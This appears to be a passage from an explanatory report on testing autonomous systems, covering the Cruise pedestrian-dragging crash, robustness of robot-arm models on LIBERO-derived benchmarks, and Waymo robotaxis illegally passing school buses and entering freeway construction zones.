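On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. The crash is a useful test for both methods because it is unusually well documented. Cruise (2024) released a redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired, together with a law firm's report on how the company dealt with regulators. Koopman (2024) combined the two into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

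The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when their light turned green. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. It carried her for 1.7 seconds, swerving left and then right, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

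She landed there 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. It started to brake and steer only a quarter of a second before the impact, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with a front wheel. Then it stopped for less than a tenth of a second and drove on.

The car drove on because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on had only the woman's raised leg in view, so the software placed her beside the car.

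The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane edge, so the software did not treat this as a place to stop. The car pulled forward at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath until a slipping wheel triggered another stop. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense. The woman survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

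Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either. Koopman replies that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented the impact. That would have required an instant reaction, so the argument is weak on its own.

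He has a stronger one in the events before that moment. The robotaxi had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but its planner did not account for a possible collision between them. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. By Exponent's own timings, the robotaxi could have taken another 2.1 seconds to decide to brake and still have stopped in time.

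### What a generator would have varied

Several conditions had to coincide for the crash to happen as it did. The table shows whether either method would have produced them, based on the published experiments for Feng and colleagues' traffic and on the controls that Waymo describes for the world model.

| Condition | Trained traffic | World model |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian stops in the next lane | No, it varies vehicles | If an engineer requests it |
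| The driver in that lane hits her without braking | No, the dangerous moves target the car under test | If an engineer requests it |
| The impact throws her into the robotaxi's path | No | If requested, but with unknown accuracy |
| Lidar detects only her leg | No | Only if the readings are accurate this close to the car |
| The map mislabels the lane edge | No | Not among the controls described |
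| The car has to choose what to do after the impact | No, a crash ends the drive | Only if the simulation continues |

The last row is the most relevant to the dragging. The result of a test that counts crashes is settled at impact, but the robotaxi made its worst decision almost two seconds later, so more tests of that kind would not have revealed it.

The world model does better, but someone has to think of what to ask for. In internal discussions after the crash, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". People who consider a situation absurd are unlikely to ask a generator for it, and Koopman warns developers not to let such judgements override methodical safety engineering.

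However, a tester could have checked for this failure without foreseeing the whole chain of events. The dragging required a person under a car that had just stopped, which can happen in many ways. A child could fall in front of the car, or a cyclist could slide beneath it. Cruise could have replaced most of the rows in the table with one condition, a person already under the car, and checked in simulation or with a dummy on a test track whether the car stayed still.

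Koopman similarly concludes that the car should be designed not to move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* also suggests waiting for confirmation from remote staff after any crash with a pedestrian, and neither precaution depends on predicting how the person ended up near or under the car.

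Once engineers know about a danger like this, generated tests are a very good way to explore it. Engineers can vary how the person is lying, which sensors are blocked and what the map shows, and repeat the test thousands of times after every software update.

The frequency of such an event remains uncertain even after it happens. If engineers estimated it by multiplying the frequencies of five separate conditions, and each was half its true value, the result would be 32 times too low. The conditions also depend on one another, since a driver who has just hit someone is much more likely to swerve. Cruise's road record barely narrows the estimate, because this was its first pedestrian injury in about five million miles of driving. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one injury per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million.

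## Robot arms on benchmarks and in unfamiliar rooms

Robot arms face the same problem away from the road, and they add difficulties of their own. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, but an arm that clears a table has to touch them. To lift a bottle, a gripper with two fingers must press hard enough for friction to carry the weight:

2μN ≥ mg

where *N* is the force of each finger, *μ* is the coefficient of friction, *m* is the bottle's mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A half-kilogram bottle weighs 4.9 newtons. If each finger presses with 5 newtons, the gripper holds the bottle when μ is 0.6 and drops it when μ is 0.4, and a wet surface could easily make that difference. A simulator uses whatever value of μ its designers give it.

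Soft objects are harder still, because a towel, for example, can fold in countless ways and changes shape at every touch. Small errors also matter more during contact. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) describes a simulated task in which a robot pushes a coaster by its edge, and success depends on the exact height of the gripper.

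What the robot sees and hears also varies. If someone bumps the camera stand, every object shifts in the image. Clutter can hide the object the robot needs, and people can ask for the same can of soup in many ways.

### The LIBERO benchmark

Many recent robots run on *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. According to *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026), LIBERO contains 130 tasks for one type of arm. A typical instruction is to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations for training.

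*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers that reported results on the LIBERO benchmark in March 2026 alone. The best models now complete 98% to 100% of the test runs in each of LIBERO's four main groups of tasks.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the LIBERO benchmark's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to notice. A model could therefore score well by repeating memorised movements. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup but still asked for the dressing, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot grasped at the empty space. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was "xxx".

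Jiang and colleagues then built a small network that cannot read instructions and receives only a number identifying the task. It completed 99.0%, 100%, 98.8% and 92.4% of the runs in the four groups. This resembles the result on nuScenes, where a planner without cameras matched two that had them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a high LIBERO score is not enough to show skill, but they don't conclude that other high-scoring models lack it.

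### Changing one condition at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing seven conditions one at a time. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for two of the models, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT.

| Condition changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Camera position or angle | 15.8 | 59.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6 | 37.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 |
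| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Background textures | 78.5 | 92.4 |
| Image noise | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Extra or moved objects | 70.4 | 77.1 |

A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because it still shows the object up close when someone moves the main camera. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8% of runs after such a move.

The fairly good scores with reworded instructions were misleading. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate in one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the models they examined tended to perform the original task instead. OpenVLA-OFT had handled new wording partly by ignoring it. A model can therefore pass a test that varies some factor because it ignores that factor.

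Fei and colleagues also combined the changes in pairs. If two changes acted independently, and a robot kept 80% of its successes under each one, it would keep 64% under both. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than this calculation predicts. Testing each change separately would therefore overestimate how well the model copes when several occur together, as they usually do in a real kitchen.

Zhou and colleagues made larger changes to the layout in LIBERO-PRO by swapping objects' positions. π0 and an older model, OpenVLA, then failed every run. π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded in 21% of its runs.

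The failures begin at smaller displacements. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) moved the object that π0.5 had to pick up progressively farther along one side of the table. The model's success rate fell from 100% to 91% at 7 centimetres, 60% at 14, 40% at 21 and 11% at 28. It failed every time at 35 centimetres, but the object was out of the arm's reach in half of those tasks.

Jiang and colleagues reasonably object that the altered scenes in these tests lie outside the range of the training data, so a low score may show that a model generalises badly rather than that it has overfitted to the benchmark. To separate the two, they changed conditions only within the training range. New starting positions drawn by LIBERO's own generator moved the scores of three models by less than one percentage point. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the official test always starts the blocks in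 the same places. When they varied the positions within the training range, the average for a model called X-VLA fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14.

The distinction matters more for improving the models than for certification, because a robot that can't find a cup 28 centimetres from its usual place is unreliable in either case.

### Newer models

Models from 2026 do much better on some changes. The next table gives percentage success rates on LIBERO-PRO for π0.5 and three of these models. RageVLA is a small model trained on deliberately varied scenes. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a reasoning model that controls the arm, and *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) tests a third approach. Some averages are calculated from the published figures.

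| Condition changed | π0.5 | HABILIS | Reasoning model | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects' appearance | 96 | 72 | 60 | 72 |
| Objects' positions | 21 | 18 | 58 | 59 |
| Wording of the instruction | 96 | 93 | 73 | 93 |
| Task | 1 | 21 | 57 | 52 |
| Table and surroundings | 53 | – | – | 86 |

The best of these models have made real progress since 2025, but they still fail in about four out of ten runs with swapped objects or a new task.

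π0.5's 1% score on new tasks may be too low because of a flaw in the test. Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual test program can send the robot the old instruction while scoring it on the new goal. They could not determine whether this had affected the published scores. π0.5 reached 26% in an independent rerun with the correct instruction, but that figure comes from an online discussion, not a reviewed paper.

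Scores on *LIBERO-Plus* have improved similarly. In 2025, OpenVLA-OFT had the highest overall score among models not trained on the altered scenes, at 69.6%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, and *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7%. Other recent results are lower: 80.0% in *RoboSeed* (2026), 76.5% in *X-World* (2026) and 69.2% in *Leap-VLA* (2026). Even ΔWAM fails in 12.2% of runs, nearly seven times its 1.8% failure rate on the original benchmark.

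The weak points also differ from model to model. ΔWAM succeeds in 96.2% of runs with a new starting pose, which was the worst problem for π0. Leap-VLA does comparatively well with new camera positions but succeeds in only about 54% of runs under changed lighting. X-World is far better than OpenVLA-OFT with a new starting pose but clearly worse with noisy images. A buyer whose kitchen has poor light would need to know about these differences, which a single average doesn't show.

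In *ASPIRE* (2026), a language model writes and debugs a separate program for each task. On changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO, these programs succeeded in 95% of runs when the tasks involved moving groceries into a basket, but in 45% of runs in a more varied group of tasks. They failed every attempt to open the middle drawer or put the bowl on the stove.

### Domain randomization

Developers can prepare a robot for variation by training it in simulations that they vary on purpose, a method called *domain randomization*. They choose factors such as colours, lighting and friction, and draw new values for each training run. They hope the robot will then handle the real world as one more variation. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres.

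The method works only for factors that the designers vary. If the table is the same height in every simulation, a robot can rely on that height without doing worse in training, and it may then fail at a lower table.

For RageVLA, Singh and Kanjilal generated more than 130,000 training runs in which they moved and rotated the objects, changed the tables and rooms, and reworded the instructions, but did not vary colours or textures. The trained model did far better than π0.5 when objects swapped places, but worse when their appearance changed. In the group of longest tasks, its success rate with changed object appearance was only 45%, compared with 92% for π0.5.

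Singh and Kanjilal also checked that the model had learned to use the objects' positions. They gave it the correct camera images but shuffled the list of positions from its vision system, and its success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. Shuffling the positions would not have affected a model that repeated memorised movements.

This comparison is between two complete systems, so the training data may not explain all of the difference. Singh and Kanjilal, who work for the company that developed RageVLA, trained it only once and tested it only in simulation. Its vision system recognises only the kinds of object that occur in LIBERO.

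Varying a factor during training doesn't always teach a robot to handle changes in it. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied runs. Its success rate with new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. ZimaBlue showed a similar gain for the camera, from 58.1% to 95.4%, after training on the altered scenes.

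These gains help developers, but they make the altered benchmark less informative. Once a model has trained on new camera positions, a high score no longer shows how it would cope with a change it wasn't trained for. Benchmark designers can respond by varying more factors. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), for example, varies the hardware set-up, including table height and the position of the robot's base.

### Simulated scores and real robots

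All of these scores come from simulation. To test whether such scores predict real performance, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) compared several models on real robots and in SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot set-ups. Across about 1,500 runs, the models' simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated. The simulations also reflected how sensitive the models were to various scene changes.

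That result applied to models that had learned from real robots. Developers have since begun to compete for high scores on the same simulations, and the rules don't forbid training in them. Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 demonstrations in the simulator, in conditions very close to the official test, and trained a tiny network for each task. Together these networks succeeded in 91 of 96 runs, compared with 92 for X-VLA, a model about 40 times as large with broad training on real and simulated robots. Simulator scores no longer distinguish a generally capable model from one trained for the test, so the correlation found in 2024 may not hold for newer entries.

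The Toyota team tested its models with unusual care, in simulation and on real robots. It wanted to know whether a model trained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations and then on one task does better than a model trained on that task alone. The people running the real trials did not know which model was in control, and the order was random. The team ran 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, model and condition. In simulation, it usually ran 200 for each combination.

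Broad training helped most when conditions changed. In simulation, the broadly trained model was clearly better on three of 16 tasks in normal conditions and on ten of 16 in changed ones. Testing only in normal conditions would have missed most of the benefit.

The robots did better in reality than in simulation on two tasks. One was turning a mug the right way up. The simulator stopped each run after a fixed time, while the people running the real trials let the robot continue. When the team cut off the real runs at the same point, the success rate was similarly low. The team has not explained the result for the other task, placing a kiwi fruit in the middle of a table.

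### How many trials a comparison needs

Fifty trials is a lot of work on a real robot, but it gives only a rough measurement. If a robot succeeds 25 times out of 50, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 36% to 64%. The number of trials needed to compare two robots with success rates *p₁* and *p₂* is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

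for each robot, with the same allowances for error as in RAND's comparison with human drivers. Fifty trials each are enough to distinguish success rates of 50% and 74%. It takes about 300 each to distinguish 50% from 60%, and about 1,230 to distinguish 50% from 55%.

Many published improvements are smaller than that. Jiang and colleagues examined claims of a new record on LIBERO and found that the published averages were enough to establish statistical significance for only 19.8% of them. Most of the rest could be real, but readers would need the result of each run to check.

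### Unfamiliar rooms

A single laboratory can't offer much variety, however many trials it runs. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore spread its tests over seven universities that owned the same type of robot. An evaluator chose any scene and task, ran two models in turn without knowing which models they were, and recorded which did better. The study collected 612 such comparisons of seven models.

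To turn the comparisons into a ranking, Atreya and colleagues started from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each robot model an ability score θ and sets

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The method for ranking models from paired comparisons was extended to account for the difficulty of each task. As a check, running all seven models on every task provided a reference ranking. The paired-comparison ranking was closer to this reference than a ranking from conventional tests at a single site was.

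This is good evidence that distributed tests can show which robot is better, but, as with driving software, a correct ranking is not enough for certification. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so seven clumsy robots can produce as clear a ranking as seven skilled ones. RoboArena's evaluators may also choose harder tasks as the models improve, which keeps the comparison useful but means that a robot's results don't measure how often it would fail in ordinary use. The Toyota team similarly notes that it could raise or lower its own success rates by making the tasks easier or harder.

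Some robots can work in places they have never seen. In 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from the training data, including putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket. After further training on LIBERO's nearly identical layouts, the same model failed most LIBERO-PRO runs with swapped objects. The narrow training data may explain those failures, so they are poor evidence that such models can never generalise.

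If a robot works in three homes chosen at random, it could still fail in up to 63% of all homes, according to the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence. Repeating the task 50 times in each kitchen would measure the robot's performance in those three kitchens more precisely, but it would not lower the 63% bound, because the sample would still contain only three homes.

A regulator would also need to know what happens when the robot fails. In the success rates above, running out of time and dropping a glass on a child's foot each count as one failed run.

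## Waymo cars and school buses in Austin, 2025-2026

A software change can also make a system start failing in a familiar situation. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped for school buses and then drove on before the children had finished getting on or off. A US school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped, including oncoming drivers on an undivided road.

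Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin Independent School District, complained that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like an ordinary stop sign, stopping and then going, and that some did not stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

### Two functions in conflict

Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). One part of the driving software predicts what other road users intend to do. Another part moves the car if the software calculates that the car is obstructing a *priority vehicle*, such as a public bus or school bus.

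Both functions are reasonable, since a car needs to anticipate what others will do and should not block a bus that is trying to pull out. But after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed the prediction method, the software sometimes wrongly classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. It then prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped, so the car drove on.

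The feature for priority vehicles was already in the software, and Waymo reports that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Its correction changed which function takes precedence:

| | Earlier prediction method | August prediction method |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the way comes first | Car stays stopped | Car sometimes drives on |
| Staying stopped for the bus comes first | Not released | Car should stay stopped |

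Testing each function separately might have revealed nothing wrong, since the predictions could be more accurate on average and the car could correctly make room for a city bus. To reveal the fault, a test had to run the complete August software in an encounter with a stopped school bus, reproduce whatever misled the prediction, and continue after the car had stopped, because the car would have passed a test that ended there.

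### From release to recall

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first event it later linked to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and the police issued no citation.

On the same day in Atlanta, someone filmed a Waymo car stopping at a side street beside a school bus, then driving around the front of the bus and along its other side while children were getting off nearby. The filings don't make clear whether this was the same event. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Its investigators noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

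Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed stopped school buses. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule. After what Waymo called "successful validation", it installed the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then the fleet had driven roughly 18 million miles since mid-September.

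Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, before the faulty release existed. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman makes a strong argument that if the failures were new, the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. The old miles still have some value, since most of the software probably stayed the same, but total mileage doesn't show which behaviours an update has changed.

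In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email sent on 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and would file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which needed no further repairs because they all already had the new software.

In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), the school district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district wrote that one car had driven past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall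 to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### Why the counts differ

Waymo, the school districts and NHTSA have all counted these events differently.

| Source of the count | Date of count | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | 20 November 2025 | 19 | Passings since the school year began |
| Waymo | 10 December 2025 | 12 | Citations linked to the August fault, all from 25 September to 14 November |
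| Austin school district | Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Passings since the school year began |
| Atlanta schools | January 2026 | 9 | Passings since May 2025 |
| NHTSA | November 2026 | Confidential | Incidents found in its investigation |

Waymo's number is lower partly because it includes only citations that the company attributed to one fault. The district's count covers 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so it starts about a month before the faulty release was widespread. Any passings in Austin or Atlanta before the release must have had another cause. Waymo's reference to an *increased* rate implies that its cars had sometimes passed buses before then.

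There are also smaller discrepancies in the counts. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23 passings for Austin in late January, one fewer than the district's earlier statement. It gives nine for Atlanta, while Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) gives six.

Detection also varies by city. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, while Atlanta's reports depend on people who happen to see a violation, as Koopman points out. A city with few reports may therefore have few violations or few cameras.

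### Whether the correction worked

Five of the first 19 passings in Austin took place after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. They are weak evidence that the correction failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and the district recorded the last of the five on 14 November. The cars involved may have been running the old software.

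Later events are harder to explain this way. The district reported another passing on 19 December, two in January and one on 25 March 2026. Its total rose by five between November and mid-January. If three of those weeks were school holidays, the rate fell from about 1.5 passings a week to 0.9. A fall at least that large would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time even if the correction had changed nothing, so the Austin figures don't show whether the correction helped.

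On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall remedy was adequate. It reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the filing lists eight citations from Austin but keeps the total confidential. Most of the known cases of Waymo cars passing school buses in Austin came before the fix, so NHTSA is probably counting a different set of incidents.

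Most of the incidents happened after the correction, but the rate may still have fallen because that period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and nearly a year passed between then and the query. Still, the later incidents show that Waymo had not solved the whole problem in November 2025. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused them, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

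### Seven buses in a parking lot

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo some of the district's buses and a parking lot for further tests. Waymo brought two cars to the four-hour session, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo called the session a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

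The session suggests that Waymo wanted more recordings of how the signals on different buses appear to its sensors. Flashing lights are hard to detect with a camera because a single image may capture them while they are off. If the company's data lacked certain makes or light patterns, it would have a gap in coverage no matter how many buses its cars had already encountered.

However, the session doesn't prove that such a gap caused the earlier passings. Waymo had traced the August fault to prediction and priorities, not to the recognition of lights. It may also have wanted the recordings only to check software that already worked. Seven buses in a parking lot offer limited variety, because the lot lacks the traffic, obstructed views and crossing children of a real stop. Hafezizadeh said "another two or three violations" followed. In March 2026, Waymo was still working with the district on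 tests of stop-arm lights, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

### The question on 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. In March, it published *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary account of one event.

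At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

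The stopped car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver then passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. After that, a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and a human driver behind the car followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none hit anyone.

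At least on the published facts, this failure differed from the one in the recall. The car had stopped correctly and left the decision to a person, who gave the wrong answer, whereas in the recall failure the car drove on because it calculated that it was blocking the bus. NTSB hasn't explained why the worker answered "No", what images the worker could see, or whether the other drivers influenced the worker or the software.

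The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, although School Bus Fleet attributed the event to human error in its headline. Even if the worker was careless, the system's design let a one-word answer send the car past a bus with its stop arms out. Waymo could have required a second worker to confirm the answer, or kept the car stopped while its own sensors might be detecting a stop arm. Either change would have drawbacks, since a car that waits for a false detection can block traffic.

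### Testing the remote worker

A test of the driving software alone would miss this failure. Suppose that Waymo's cars meet *N* stopped school buses a week. The software wrongly passes in a share *s* of these encounters without asking anyone, and it asks remote assistance in a share *a*. If workers wrongly tell the car that it may go in a share *w* of the cases they receive, the expected number of illegal passings is

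N × (s + a × w)

As an invented example, if the cars encountered 2,000 school buses a week, asked a remote worker a question in 5% of those encounters, and got a wrong answer to 1% of the questions, they would illegally pass an average of one bus a week, even if the software made no mistakes of its own. A simulation in which the remote worker always answers correctly sets the rate of wrong answers, *w*, to zero and would report no illegal passings.

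Testers therefore have to measure the workers' answers as well. By the zero-failure formula, workers would have to answer 299 representative questions without an error to show with 95% confidence that their error rate is below 1%. The questions would have to come with the same images, delays and workload as in service. Changing the prompt's wording or the worker's screen could alter the result, just as a software update could.

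NHTSA had already taken this view of the system before the January event. It defined the system under investigation to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the automated driving in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025), sent on 3 December. It also asked Waymo how remote workers help decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus, and how the company designs and changes the interface those workers use.

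If every simulated driver on East Oltorf Street obeys the law, the simulation never includes several cars passing a school bus while the car under test waits. The *reaction* requirement therefore includes people who break the rules, especially where they often do so.

The NTSB has since added the 25 March school bus incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). The NTSB's account of the January event is still preliminary, and the agency has not yet issued the safety recommendations it plans. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

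### What the filings leave open

Waymo's recall filing doesn't identify the tests behind the August release or the "successful validation" of the correction. NHTSA asked for all relevant tests and simulations, along with their criteria and results. The evidence available before release did not prevent the behaviour from reaching the road, but without the test information, the case doesn't show why.

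Perhaps no test included a school bus that stayed in place long enough. Perhaps the simulated buses moved or flashed in a way that did not cause the new prediction method to make the error. Or the tests may have been suitable but too few. If the fault appeared in one encounter in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of it not appearing in 500 simulated encounters. These explanations call for different remedies, and only the first would mean that the test set lacked the situation.

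### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said in January 2026 that the cars handled thousands of school bus encounters every week and that none of the events under investigation involved a collision. The company also points to its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. This crash record is relevant to the danger children face, but it does not measure how often the cars obey a stop arm.

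Human drivers often break this law. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million violations a year in the United States, and Austin's school district records a little over 7,000 a year. Koopman still estimates that Waymo's record is "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers, but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't show how he did it in the post.

The Austin data allow a rough check of Koopman's figure. If half the year's violations had occurred by mid-January, Waymo's 24 were about one in 150 of those. Its cars would match human drivers if they also accounted for one in 150 encounters with stopped school buses. If they accounted for one in 1,500, Koopman's figure would be about right. In December 2025, NHTSA requested the missing number, a count of how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus.

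Koopman's other objection, which doesn't depend on the average, is that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, while Waymo's software kept driving. Austin's human offenders are mostly different people, and only about 2% repeat the offence after a citation, whereas a fault in Waymo's software can recur in every car that runs it until the company finds and fixes the cause.

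## Waymo cars in freeway construction zones, 2026

Freeway construction zones vary more than stopped school buses do, and they can change overnight. A crew may close a lane at 10 p.m., move the closure half a mile at 2 a.m. and clear it before the morning traffic. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In spring 2026, its cars drove into construction zones in Arizona and California. The company corrected the software, but its cars did so again that autumn.

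### Thirteen entries in spring

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. A company safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes, including better awareness of freeway closures.

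On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed construction lanes on freeways by driving between the cones. Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo car there that month. He saw construction signs and lights, with "police in the distance, and it sped up", according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

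Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. All of them had the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system and could use freeways without a human driver.

### Two causes

For the Phoenix entries, Waymo says in the filing only that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area entries, it says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo does not identify those hazards or say how many of the seven entries each cause explains.

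The two causes need different tests. Recorded logs are enough to check whether the software notices a closed ramp, but checking how it chooses between two dangers requires a closed-loop test. As with the school buses in Austin, each function is reasonable by itself. A car should move away from a truck drifting towards it and stay out of a closed lane.

Waymo has not published how its software makes this choice, but many planners compare the costs of the possible paths. In a simplified version, *H* is the cost of staying close to the hazard, *Z* is the cost of driving in a closed lane, and *p* is the probability, in the software's estimate, that the lane is closed. The car enters the lane if

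p × Z < H

With *Z* at 100 and *H* at 30, the car moves over whenever the software is less than 30% sure that the lane is closed. Poor recognition and a badly chosen priority can therefore combine to make the car enter a closed lane when neither would alone. Doubling *Z* lowers the threshold to 15%, but then the car will stay beside the truck if a stray cone makes the software 20% sure that an open lane is closed.

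### The correction in June

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it. The software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when the car may be in one, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.

Slowing down is a sensible precaution because it doesn't require the software to be certain. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 70 metres to stop from 65 mph, but only about 20 metres from 35 mph.

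Waymo also made changes outside the car, improving how it identifies planned construction zones in advance and giving remote assistance more ways to help a car that has already entered one.

According to the filing, Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July. The filing may include drives without paying passengers, which would explain the difference.

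### November 2026

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The dates come from a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

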